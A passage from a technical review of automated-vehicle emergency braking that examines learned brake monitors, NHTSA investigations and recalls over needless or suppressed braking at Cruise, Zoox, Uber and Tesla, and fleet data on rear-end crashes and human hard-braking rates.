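Li Auto first ran the network in shadow mode, in which the software logs each decision to brake but doesn't act on it. The company used a version trained on a billion unlabelled windows. Over the first 10 million km, specialists reviewed every logged activation and double-checked each verdict. They judged more than 100 activations justified for every false one.

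Shadow mode makes needless braking easier to judge, because the recording shows what happens when the system doesn't intervene. If the car drives on without incident, braking would probably have been needless. Reviewers still have to use judgement when the human driver brakes or swerves, because the danger may have been real until the driver acted.

The ratio doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily. Over 10 million km, 200 justified activations and one false one would give the same ratio as 20,000 justified and 100 false, but the second case would mean a false alarm every 100,000 km. The ratio also doesn't show how often the network failed to brake when it should have, because the specialists reviewed only the moments when it would have braked.

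To have so few false activations, a brake must activate only when a collision is almost certain, but the threshold rule calls for braking on much weaker evidence. Waiting that long makes sense when an attentive driver handles the doubtful cases, but in a driverless car the planner has to handle them.

Li Auto then let the network apply the brakes in hundreds of thousands of cars. Over six months and more than a billion kilometres, the cars drove 35% farther per accident than with the company's rule-based brake, or about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. The accident count combines owners' reports with data from impact sensors in the car's body, so it should include cars struck from behind after braking, which the simulation left out.

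This is much stronger evidence than a simulator score, but Li Auto withheld the details needed to check it. Citing a compliance review, the company published only the relative improvement and not the number of accidents. It also doesn't give the number of activations, a margin of error or the method for matching the two groups. If the rule-based figure came from another season or from older cars, part of the 35% could be unrelated to the new brake.

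### Monitors that read the planner's own forecasts

A brake layer can use information the planner has already computed instead of detecting obstacles again. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built RiskMonitor, a small network that estimates whether the planner's latest plan will lead to a collision. One version uses only the planner's internal representations of the plan and of nearby road users. A second version, RiskMonitor-G, also uses the predicted positions of those road users relative to the planned path. Neither version changes the planner.

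They connected both versions to UniAD, an end-to-end planner, in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that puts the car on course for a collision with a stationary, oncoming or crossing road user. When the estimated risk passed a threshold, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² until it stopped, then stayed there. For comparison, they tested a simple rule that made the car brake if the plan overlapped with a predicted path.

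| Other road user | UniAD alone | With the simple rule | With RiskMonitor-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 36.6% collided | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Crossing | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

The version without explicit positions averaged 26.5%. It did better than RiskMonitor-G against oncoming vehicles, at 43.6%. Braking helps less against oncoming vehicles because they can still hit a stopped car.

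NeuroNCAP can't measure the harm done by false alarms, because every scene is dangerous and a car that stops for good isn't penalized. The error rates found when setting the alarm thresholds suggest that the harm would be large. The team chose the thresholds by cross-validation on scenes kept out of training. Across the five sets of scenes used for this, RiskMonitor-G raised an alarm for 6% to 20% of the harmless plans and missed 4% to 56% of those that would have led to a collision.

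Xiong and colleagues measured false alarms more directly on 50 minutes of recorded city driving, using four different planners. They counted a plan as a collision if it came within 1 m of where another road user actually went in the next three seconds, and treated consecutive plans of this kind as one episode. For RiskMonitor-G, the results were:

| False alarms | Collision episodes missed, depending on the planner |
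|---|---|
| One every two minutes | 46% to 66% |
| One every minute | 31% to 55% |
| One every 30 seconds | 16% to 29% |

No passenger would accept an emergency stop every two minutes, and even at that rate the monitor misses about half of the episodes. The test is stricter than real driving in one respect, because the planners entered a new "collision" episode every 26 to 45 seconds although the human who was actually driving didn't crash. In many of these episodes, the planner would have corrected itself half a second later. The researchers point out that 50 minutes of driving is too little to measure a tolerable rate, such as one false alarm an hour, and they don't claim that the monitor is ready for the road.

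A monitor that relies on the planner's perception also misses some collisions with objects the planner failed to detect. In 11% to 21% of the collision samples, the planner had not detected the object. With UniAD as the planner and a threshold that raised an alarm for 10% of harmless plans, RiskMonitor-G caught 79% of the collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected ones.

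### A brake with its own sensor

A separate sensor can detect objects that the planner has missed. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a brake layer designed for an experimental vehicle. The layer has its own lidar, mounted low at the front, and takes only the planned path from the main system. It is simple enough to run on cheap hardware.

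The layer first calculates the area that the car's body will sweep along the planned path. On a tight turn, the front outer corner swings wider than the rear wheels, so a corridor of the wrong shape can miss an obstacle or include a parked car. The researchers simulated an obstacle at the outer edge of the turn, at speeds of up to 30 km/h. A simple four-sided zone detected it every time, but too late to prevent a collision in 36% of trials. A strip traced by the two rear corners missed it in 58% of trials. With the full swept area, the car detected the obstacle and stopped before hitting it every time. Every trial had a real obstacle in the way, so the test couldn't reveal false alarms.

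If an object inside the corridor has just appeared and its speed is still unknown, the layer brakes when the object blocks the stopping distance for two lidar scans in a row, at ten scans a second. It brakes at once if the object is very close and wide enough. After three scans, the layer has a speed estimate and waits until braking is urgent. It can also brake on a combination of weaker signs.

Pan and colleagues tested these decisions in two types of simulated encounter, with 200,000 encounters of each type. When counting misses, they left out collisions that even immediate braking couldn't have prevented.

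| Encounter | Avoidable collisions without a brake command | Harmless encounters with one |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 75 of 140,292 (0.05%) | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Small target, such as a pedestrian, crosses | 8,387 of 34,663 (24.2%) | 799 of 71,497 (1.1%) |

The result for the vehicle ahead looks excellent, but 18 harmless encounters are too few to give a useful estimate of the false alarm rate. The crossing test had enough dangerous and harmless encounters to show the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and braking in time. Pan and colleagues required danger signs to persist over several scans to keep false alarms rare, so the layer reacts to a narrow target like a pedestrian only when the gap is already small. A false alarm rate of 1.1% may also be too high in a city, because a car that passes 100 people crossing nearby each day would make about one needless emergency stop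 a day.

The miss rate for crossings also makes the layer look more effective than it is, because it counts brake commands rather than collisions prevented. On average, the command came 0.35 seconds before impact. The simulated brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond and about 0.15 seconds more to build up force, so in a typical case the car would barely have slowed down.

Pan and colleagues defend this setting on the grounds that the layer is a last resort for pedestrians who appear suddenly. They expect the main system to deal with any pedestrian who stays visible for several scans. This works only if the planner reliably brakes for visible obstacles, which GatedVLA's planner did not do. In about two-fifths of its frontal collisions without the brake layer, the nearest vehicle ahead was stationary or barely moving.

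## Defect investigations and recalls over braking

Some of the most detailed accounts of bad braking on public roads come from defect investigations, in which NHTSA examines whether a fault in a vehicle or its software makes crashes more likely. If an investigation leads to a recall, the manufacturer files a report describing the defect and the remedy. A robotaxi company that owns all its cars has often installed the corrected software months earlier, so the recall may not change how the cars drive. Companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, and most of the robotaxi investigations below began with these reports.

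### Braking for someone behind

NHTSA began investigating Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, on 12 December 2022, after receiving reports of three crashes involving hard braking, with two injuries (NHTSA, 2022). In all three, the car had braked in response to a road user approaching quickly from behind, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). Each car had a safety driver in the driver's seat.

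In August 2024, Cruise recalled the software of its whole US fleet of 1,194 vehicles. It gave three causes of unexpected braking when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly came up close behind:

- The software wrongly predicted where the follower was about to go.
- The follower was so close that the sensors became less precise.
- The software wrongly responded to a perceived risk ahead that had nothing to do with the follower.

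Braking for a cyclist behind the car can make sense if she is about to overtake and cut in, because it gives her more room in front. But if she stays behind the car, braking brings the two closer together. Suppose a motorcycle is 10 m behind a car and gaining on it at 5 m/s, so that the time to collision is two seconds. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rider does nothing, they collide after 1.3 seconds, at a relative speed of about 10 m/s instead of 5. If a planner wrongly predicts that someone behind will cut in, its braking can therefore help cause a collision.

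Cruise did not accept that its cars had a defect. It told NHTSA that their rate of unexpected braking was very low, "much lower than a human driver", and that software updates had reduced it further. NHTSA asked for a recall in July 2024, and Cruise agreed to close the investigation.

The comparison with human drivers is hard to assess because the recall report omits the rates, doesn't name the human-driver datasets and doesn't define unexpected braking. If the human figures count all hard braking, they include many stops for hazards that the driver behind could also see. A car that brakes hard less often than people do could still be more dangerous to follow if more of its braking has no visible reason.

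### Ten crashes and 7,632 hard brakings

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the summary that closed the Cruise investigation, reports that Cruise's software commanded 7,632 hard-braking events and that Cruise vehicles contributed to ten crashes. Four of these crashes involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and caused an injury. Cruise counted eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that "may be related" to the defect.

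Ten crashes in 7,632 hard brakings is one for every 763, or 0.13%. The risk from needless braking alone may be different, because NHTSA selected the events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not the braking was appropriate. The events therefore include an unknown number of justified stops. If a tenth of the events were needless and all ten crashes came from those, the risk would be 1.3% per needless braking. If only a hundredth were needless, it would be 13%.

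The true figure could also be lower than 0.13%, because the count leaves out needless braking below the threshold, which probably leads to fewer crashes per event. It is also unclear from the summary whether the braking was needless in all ten crashes. Even an accurate single figure would mean little, because the risk of a rear-end crash ranges from zero when nobody is behind to much higher than average when another vehicle is following closely.

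These differences would change when a planner should brake. At the 1,000-to-1 weighting used earlier, a 0.13% chance of an equally bad rear-end crash raises the braking threshold from 0.1% to 0.23%, and a 1.3% chance raises it to 1.4%. A developer can't tell from the Cruise figures which of these chances is closer to the truth.

NHTSA's files probably contain better figures. The agency asked Cruise to report its monthly mileage and every braking above 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), which is slightly below nuPlan's comfort limit of 4.05 m/s². It also asked which of these brakings were at least partly a response to a road user who was not ahead of the car. Dividing their number by the mileage would show how often the cars braked this hard for someone beside or behind them. The closing summary includes neither number, and it doesn't indicate whether the 7,632 events were counted using the 0.4 g threshold.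 NHTSA also collected information from five other operators, but the summary doesn't compare them with Cruise.

### Two motorcycle collisions in April 2024

Similar braking faults contributed to two collisions at Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, within five days. Both involved test vehicles with safety drivers.

On 24 April, a Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas braked hard for a cyclist beside it. A motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake, and hit the vehicle. Zoox accepts that the braking was unnecessarily hard. Shepardson and Sophia of Reuters report that the software could overreact when the traffic light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crossing. This is a particularly bad time to brake, because everyone behind expects the vehicle to pull away.

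On 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic in San Francisco came up quickly behind a Zoox vehicle and moved across from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. This matches the first of Cruise's three causes. The Las Vegas case resembles the third, because the vehicle was responding to a cyclist unrelated to the rider behind.

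Zoox introduced temporary measures the day after each collision, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May. Zoox updated the software in its test vehicles in July and in its driverless robotaxis in November. It told NHTSA that neither fault had recurred since 28 April and that neither had occurred on the driverless robotaxis. Its preliminary view was that neither fault was a defect, because the situations were rare and the likely harm was small. It nevertheless recalled the software of 258 vehicles in March 2025, citing NHTSA's position and a wish to be transparent.

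NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which examined Zoox's hard-braking events, reports that the company's vehicles contributed to four collisions, more than Zoox's account describes. All four involved a vulnerable road user and three caused an injury, which weakens the argument that the likely harm was small. The extra collisions don't necessarily contradict Zoox's statement that the faults hadn't recurred. One has a lower report number than the two April crashes, so Zoox probably reported it earlier. The Standing General Order didn't require a report of the other.

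The absence of further cases is limited evidence that the situations are rare, because the fleet was small and Zoox's temporary measures, in force from the day after each collision, may have prevented repeats. The summary gives no total for Zoox's hard-braking events, so the crude ratio available for Cruise can't be calculated for Zoox.

A safety driver offers little protection against this kind of braking. One was on board in the three crashes that prompted the Cruise investigation and in both April crashes at Zoox. The driver can brake when the software fails to, but by the time they notice needless braking and press the accelerator, the vehicle behind may already have hit them.

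### Stopping in the path of another car

A needless stop can also leave a car in front of traffic coming from another direction. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was travelling at about 40 mph (18 m/s) in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. Cruise's software predicted that it would turn right into the road the Cruise car was entering, so the Cruise car braked hard and stopped partway through its turn. The other car then left its lane, drove straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side.

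Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) attributes the braking to the "reflexive planner", a safety feature meant to prevent severe frontal collisions. Its purpose was therefore similar to that of an emergency brake layer. Cruise argues that the software had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to cause a serious collision. The police found the other driver most at fault. But Cruise also found that the next version of the software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

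Emergency brake layers are usually designed on the assumption that stopping is safe. Stopping in the middle of a junction is safe only if other drivers go around the car or stop too. A benchmark score might not reflect a mistaken stop, since nuPlan doesn't penalize a planner for a collision that happens while its car is stationary.

Cruise reported one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in several million. The figure also excludes any turns in which the reflexive planner braked needlessly but nobody hit the car. Cruise recalled the software on 80 vehicles after suspending these turns across its fleet until an update was ready.

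In April 2025, a Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas after wrongly predicting another car's movement. The car was edging out of a driveway, and the robotaxi, travelling at more than 40 mph, predicted that it would continue into the lane. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), the software relied too heavily on this prediction when planning its path. The other car stopped, and the robotaxi could not respond in time. Nobody was hurt. Contingency planning is meant to handle this kind of situation.

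### Suppressed braking in Tempe

Trying to prevent needless braking can also contribute to a fatal crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the car's software handled emergencies.

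The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or with a jerk above 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber told the investigators it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

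If the hazard was still there after that second, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

| Time before impact | What the software took her for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | An unknown object | None; predicted to stay where it was |
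| 4.2 to 2.7 s | A vehicle or an unknown object, alternating | None; predicted to stay still or to travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | A bicycle | None; predicted to stay still, then to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | A bicycle, in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 s | A bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

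Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (17 m/s).

Removing the suppression delay would have lowered the impact speed much less without a looser jerk limit. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s, about 22 m from the point of impact, and already slowing gently for a turn. To stop in time, it needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s², but the software's limit was 7 m/s². If it had braked at once within its jerk limit of 5 m/s³, it would still have hit her at about 14 m/s. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, the impact speed would have been about 10 m/s. These estimates are based on the recorded speeds and ignore the time brakes take to respond.

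Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and there was no way to prioritize their braking commands, not because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them by slowing the car enough for her to get out of its path, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

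The NTSB attributed the crash chiefly to the operator, who was looking down at her mobile phone for most of the last six seconds. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking can be technically reasonable in a system under development, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. The design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, yet the car did not alert her when the suppression began.

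Uber had some reason to worry about erratic braking. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended its test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves. The NTSB doesn't report how many of those crashes followed needless braking.

After the crash, Uber gradually removed the suppression, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the severity of an impact. It also worked with Volvo to keep the car's built-in emergency braking switched on. Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence that the suppression had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

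With better perception and prediction, the car would not have needed an emergency response. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian about 88 m away and correctly predicted that she would cross. From that distance, the car could have stopped by braking at 2.3 m/s².

### Phantom braking with a driver at the wheel

The largest of these investigations concerned Tesla cars that slowed suddenly while a driver-assistance system was controlling their speed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) lists 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars under investigation when it opened in February 2022. The investigation covered 695,000 cars by the time NHTSA closed it on 29 June 2026, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) counts reports about 25,900 of them, or one in 27. NHTSA identified no collisions and required no action from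 Tesla.

The car typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with nothing ahead in its lane. The average deceleration therefore ranged from 1.5 m/s² (10 mph over three seconds) to 8.9 m/s² (20 mph over one second). Many of the complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data also coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from combined radar and camera sensing to cameras alone. Both details suggest a perception problem, although NHTSA did not name a cause.

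NHTSA considered the demonstrated hazard low because the cars stayed in their lanes and the gap to the car behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. A rough calculation supports this. If the following driver copies the slowdown one second later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by one second, which is 4.5 to 9 m here. At 30 m/s, a car following one second behind has a gap of 30 m, so a collision would require a much closer follower or a much slower reaction.

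This reassurance applies less to driverless cars. Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and none of the cars came to a complete stop. A robotaxi has no driver to override the braking, and it usually drives in cities, where motorcycles and bicycles can follow within a few metres.

Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. In February and March 2022, Tesla had released updates aimed at unexpected braking, which may explain much of the fall. But NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage, so some owners may have stopped reporting the problem once it was no longer in the news. NHTSA also states that closing the investigation is not a finding that no defect exists.

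### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary vehicles has prompted more serious complaints. In an investigation of Honda CR-V and Accord cars, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of inadvertent emergency braking, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system's limitations. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) reports that a similar investigation into about 295,000 Honda Insight and Passport cars moved to a more detailed stage in January 2025. Emergency braking systems are designed to brake hard, which may be why these complaints mention crashes and the Tesla complaints did not.

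Heavy lorries can have the same problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), sent to Daimler Trucks in April, concerns 32 reports of Freightliner and Western Star vehicles braking with no collision hazard. NHTSA asked Daimler for any false alarm rate the system was required to meet and for its receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of real dangers a detector catches against its false alarms at each trigger setting. Simulated tests of emergency brake layers have produced parts of such a curve. A complete curve for Daimler's system would show how many more real emergencies it would miss if Daimler made it less sensitive.

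Recent robotaxi cases mostly concern cars that did too little to avoid a hazard. In 2026, NHTSA began investigating about 200 vehicles run by the robotaxi company Avride, after 16 crashes in which they changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid something in the road. The investigation covers the vehicles' "assertiveness". Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2026) describes an empty vehicle that drove into a smoke-covered fire scene in June 2026 before braking hard. The vehicle braked late for a hazard it should have avoided earlier. None of the ten newest investigations that NHTSA listed on 19 November 2026 concerned needless braking, and one concerned Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses.

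This doesn't establish that needless braking by robotaxis has become less common. An investigation usually begins when there are enough crashes or complaints, and needless braking that doesn't cause a crash rarely draws complaints. Passengers can't tell whether the car braked for a cyclist they couldn't see, so they may not know there was a fault to report. Measuring how often robotaxis brake needlessly requires fleet data with a known mileage.

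### Was the planner to blame?

These cases show that several kinds of braking fault occur on real roads, but they rarely show whether a learned planner was responsible. If a car brakes for a motorcyclist who was never going to cut in, its planner may be responding sensibly to a bad prediction, in which case replacing the planner would change little. Cruise's 2024 remedy improved perception, prediction and planning together, and Zoox describes its software as having "incorrectly anticipated a collision", which could involve any of the three. None of the recall reports specifies whether the part that chose to brake was a trained network or a set of written rules.

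The Tesla investigation is even less specific, because NHTSA examined basic cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving together. Only the Tempe report traces a decision step by step. The faults it found were unstable classification, discarded tracking data and a written rule about when to brake, so the crash is not evidence against learned planners.

Investigators could separate prediction errors from planning errors by replaying a logged event with the road user's actual path in place of the predicted one. If the software no longer brakes, the prediction was at fault. Otherwise, the planner probably was. NHTSA asked Cruise for the necessary material, including the predicted paths and the confidence in them, but no such test appears in the closing summary. The method would be harder to apply to an end-to-end planner that makes no explicit predictions, because investigators would have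 nothing to replace.

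## Braking and rear-end crashes in fleet data

The Cruise and Zoox recalls show that needless braking can contribute to a crash, but not whether this happens often enough to make automated cars more dangerous to follow than human-driven ones. To find out, researchers need the number of times other drivers hit the automated cars from behind, the distance those cars drove, and the same figures for human-driven cars. Waymo publishes enough mileage data for this comparison, but most other operators of driverless cars release little or none.

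### How often other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind

The most direct comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares roughly the first 50 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars, up to the end of 2024, with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate.

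Automated-vehicle companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, while people report only some of their crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the car. They judged 159 of the 736 crashes from all companies reportable or possibly reportable, including 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars.

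| Crash type | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead (two vehicles) | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Hit from behind (two vehicles) | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |

Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven ones. But the estimate is based on only 13 crashes, and its confidence interval just includes zero difference. If the researchers had judged nine more of Waymo's minor rear-end crashes reportable, the difference would have disappeared.

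Waymo's own figures cover more driving but are less specific. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and Waymo counts 88 front-to-rear crashes that injured someone. It estimates that human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance in the same parts of each city, so Waymo had 48% fewer. The method follows a peer-reviewed comparison that Kusano and colleagues published in 2025, when the total was 56.7 million miles.

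The 48% reduction covers all rear-end crashes, whether the Waymo car was struck or struck someone else. Each two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the human-driven car would be the one struck in about half of the 169 human cases, or 85. In Teoh and colleagues' data, other drivers hit Waymo's cars 13 times for every two times Waymo's cars hit someone else. If Waymo's 88 crashes divide the same way, its cars were struck in about 76 of them, only 10% fewer than the human figure.

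Even this small advantage depends on Waymo raising the human figure to allow for the roughly 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human figure would fall from 85 to about 57, and Waymo's cars would do worse than human-driven ones. Waymo doesn't correct the human figure for crashes that set off an airbag, so those offer a check. It counts 34 such front-to-rear crashes, compared with 57 expected. Dividing these totals in the same way gives about 29 strikes from behind for both Waymo and human drivers.

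Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the share of driving done overnight is four times as large for the company's cars as for the average person. People drive 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m., but they crash two to six times as often during those hours. If their crash rate is four times as high then, matching Waymo's hours would raise the human benchmark for all crashes by about a seventh. The adjustment for rear-end crashes could be larger or smaller, since there are more drunk drivers at night but fewer cars to follow.

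Most likely, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind about as often as they hit human-driven ones, or somewhat less often, while most other kinds of crash have become much rarer. That is an average over many software releases. If one release doubled the rate of injury crashes from behind for 5 million miles, it would add only one or two crashes to the total, too few to notice.

### A larger share of fewer crashes

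Rear-end crashes make up a large share of robotaxi crashes, but that alone doesn't show that robotaxis brake badly, because the share also rises when other kinds of crashes become rarer. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, and in ten of them another driver hits their car from behind. If an automated fleet covers the same distance and is also hit from behind ten times, but has only 20 other crashes, then strikes from behind make up 33% of its crashes, compared with 10% for the human drivers, even though the rate is the same.

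The pattern is similar at Waymo. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's vehicles were struck from behind in 20% of their crashes (13 of 64), compared with 11% for human drivers, even though Waymo's rate is lower. In Waymo's own figures, front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of all injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark.

A small share of front-to-rear crashes can be just as misleading. These made up 17% of the reportable crashes of Cruise's driverless cars, compared with 30% of Waymo's, even though Cruise, not Waymo, recalled its software over unexpected braking. Cruise's share was lower because it had many crashes of other kinds. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often per mile in San Francisco than human drivers did, while Waymo's crashed less often.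 Waymo's results therefore can't be assumed to apply to other companies.

Researchers can also compare how often a car strikes another vehicle and how often it is struck in rear-end crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal crash reports from every operator. In the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars, the automated car struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time it was struck. For human drivers the ratio is 1. A low ratio could mean that automated cars rarely hit other vehicles or that other vehicles often hit them. Teoh and colleagues' rates suggest the first, at least for Waymo, because its cars run into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers do.

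### Was the automated car braking?

A car's braking may be causing crashes even if the car is hit from behind at an ordinary rate. A car that keeps a long gap and slows early should be easier to follow than most, so needless braking could be cancelling out part of that benefit. To find out, researchers have to look at what the car was doing just before each crash.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 14 rear-end crashes from real driving and two from simulation. In all but one of the 16, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. In six of the real crashes, the Waymo car had stopped for a traffic light or sign, and in two it was slowing gradually. Harsh braking therefore can't explain more than about half of the real crashes.

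Jang considered whether abrupt braking might make automated cars more likely to be hit, and found no sign of it in how they were moving. Among cars hit from behind, 52% of the automated ones were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of the human-driven ones. This is weak reassurance, because a car that brakes hard and is hit before it stops counts as moving, so needless braking would also lower the stationary share. But a car creeping towards a junction counts as moving too, so the difference could have another cause.

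*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) found a more direct link. When a test car was driving itself, deceleration before a crash was associated with 49% higher odds that the crash was a rear-end one. At those odds, a 50% chance would become about 60%. The link didn't appear in crashes where a person was driving. The paper suggests that following drivers may not react in time when an automated car slows suddenly. The analysis includes only crashes, so it can't show how often the same deceleration happened without one. It also doesn't establish that the deceleration was unnecessary.

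The written accounts of crashes may not settle the matter, because the operators write them. Jang had a language model read the accounts and identify which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car was the striker in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striker in only seven of them. The model apparently followed the operator's framing despite instructions to rely on the contact itself. An account that mentions "slowing for traffic" could describe a gentle stop or a harsh one. A record of the car's deceleration and the gap behind it in the last five seconds before the crash would distinguish the two.

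### How often people brake hard

Google has published some of the largest measurements of human braking. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) uses wheel-speed data from cars whose drivers were navigating with Android Auto in September 2025, covering about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) defines a hard-braking event as a deceleration of more than 3 m/s².

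| Road type | Hard brakings per 1,000 miles: California, Virginia | Crashes per million miles: California, Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Local roads | 30, 20 | 7.5, 6.8 |
| Arterial roads | 30, 30 | 7.0, 8.1 |
| Highways with ordinary junctions | 20, 2 | 6.2, 6.4 |
| Freeways | 3, 3 | 5.1, 2.1 |

People therefore brake hard about once every 30 to 50 miles in town and every 330 miles on freeways. On a five-mile city trip, a passenger would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of feeling a hard brake. Virginia's hard-braking figure for ordinary highways is a tenth of California's, although the two states' crash rates are almost the same, so it may be a misprint. The sample also leaves out trips driven without navigation, which are often on familiar routes.

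No robotaxi company seems to have published a comparable hard-braking rate. At the human rate for city streets in California, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have included about 8 million hard brakings, so even a few weeks of its data would be enough to estimate its rate precisely.

A fair comparison would need the same threshold for both groups. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) describes commercial data that count braking as hard from 2.638 m/s², while NHTSA asked Cruise for data on all braking above 3.9 m/s². A stop at 2.8 m/s² would meet only the first threshold, and one at 3.5 m/s² would also meet Google's but not NHTSA's. The roads must match too, because a car that stays off freeways will brake hard about ten times as often per mile as one that drives only on freeways.

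### Dangerous roads and dangerous braking

Roads with more hard braking tend to have more crashes. Li and colleagues compared the braking data with ten years of police-reported crashes, allowing for traffic, road type, ramps and the number of lanes. The link was statistically significant in both Virginia and California. In their model, a stretch of road with twice as much hard braking has about 17% more crashes in Virginia, but only 1.4% more in California.

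The Californian model predicts only 9% more crashes on a road with 70 times as much hard braking, but about three and a half times as many on a road with a ramp as on one without. Google's main example makes the link between braking and crashes look stronger than the model's estimate. At a merge between two Californian freeways, drivers brake hard 70 times as often as on the average freeway in the state, and there was a crash about every six weeks for a decade.

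Braking data accumulate faster than crash data. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many stretches of road as crashes did, so a road authority can identify a bad junction without waiting years for crashes to happen there.

Where drivers brake also seems to matter. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) describes a comparison of eight junctions with traffic lights over four and a half years, in which rear-end crashes were strongly associated with hard braking more than 400 feet (about 120 m) before the stop line. Drivers who brake that far back may have just reached the end of a queue, where the people behind them don't yet expect to stop.

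None of this shows that one vehicle's braking causes crashes, because the layout of a road can lead to more of both. Suppose a merge produces 100 dangerous moments per million miles and a quiet road produces ten. On both roads, drivers brake hard in 90% of these moments. They crash 1% of the time when they brake and half the time when they don't. Per million miles, the merge then has 90 hard-braking events and 5.9 crashes, while the quiet road has nine hard-braking events and 0.59 crashes. The merge has ten times as much hard braking and ten times as many crashes, even though braking makes a crash 50 times less likely in each dangerous moment.

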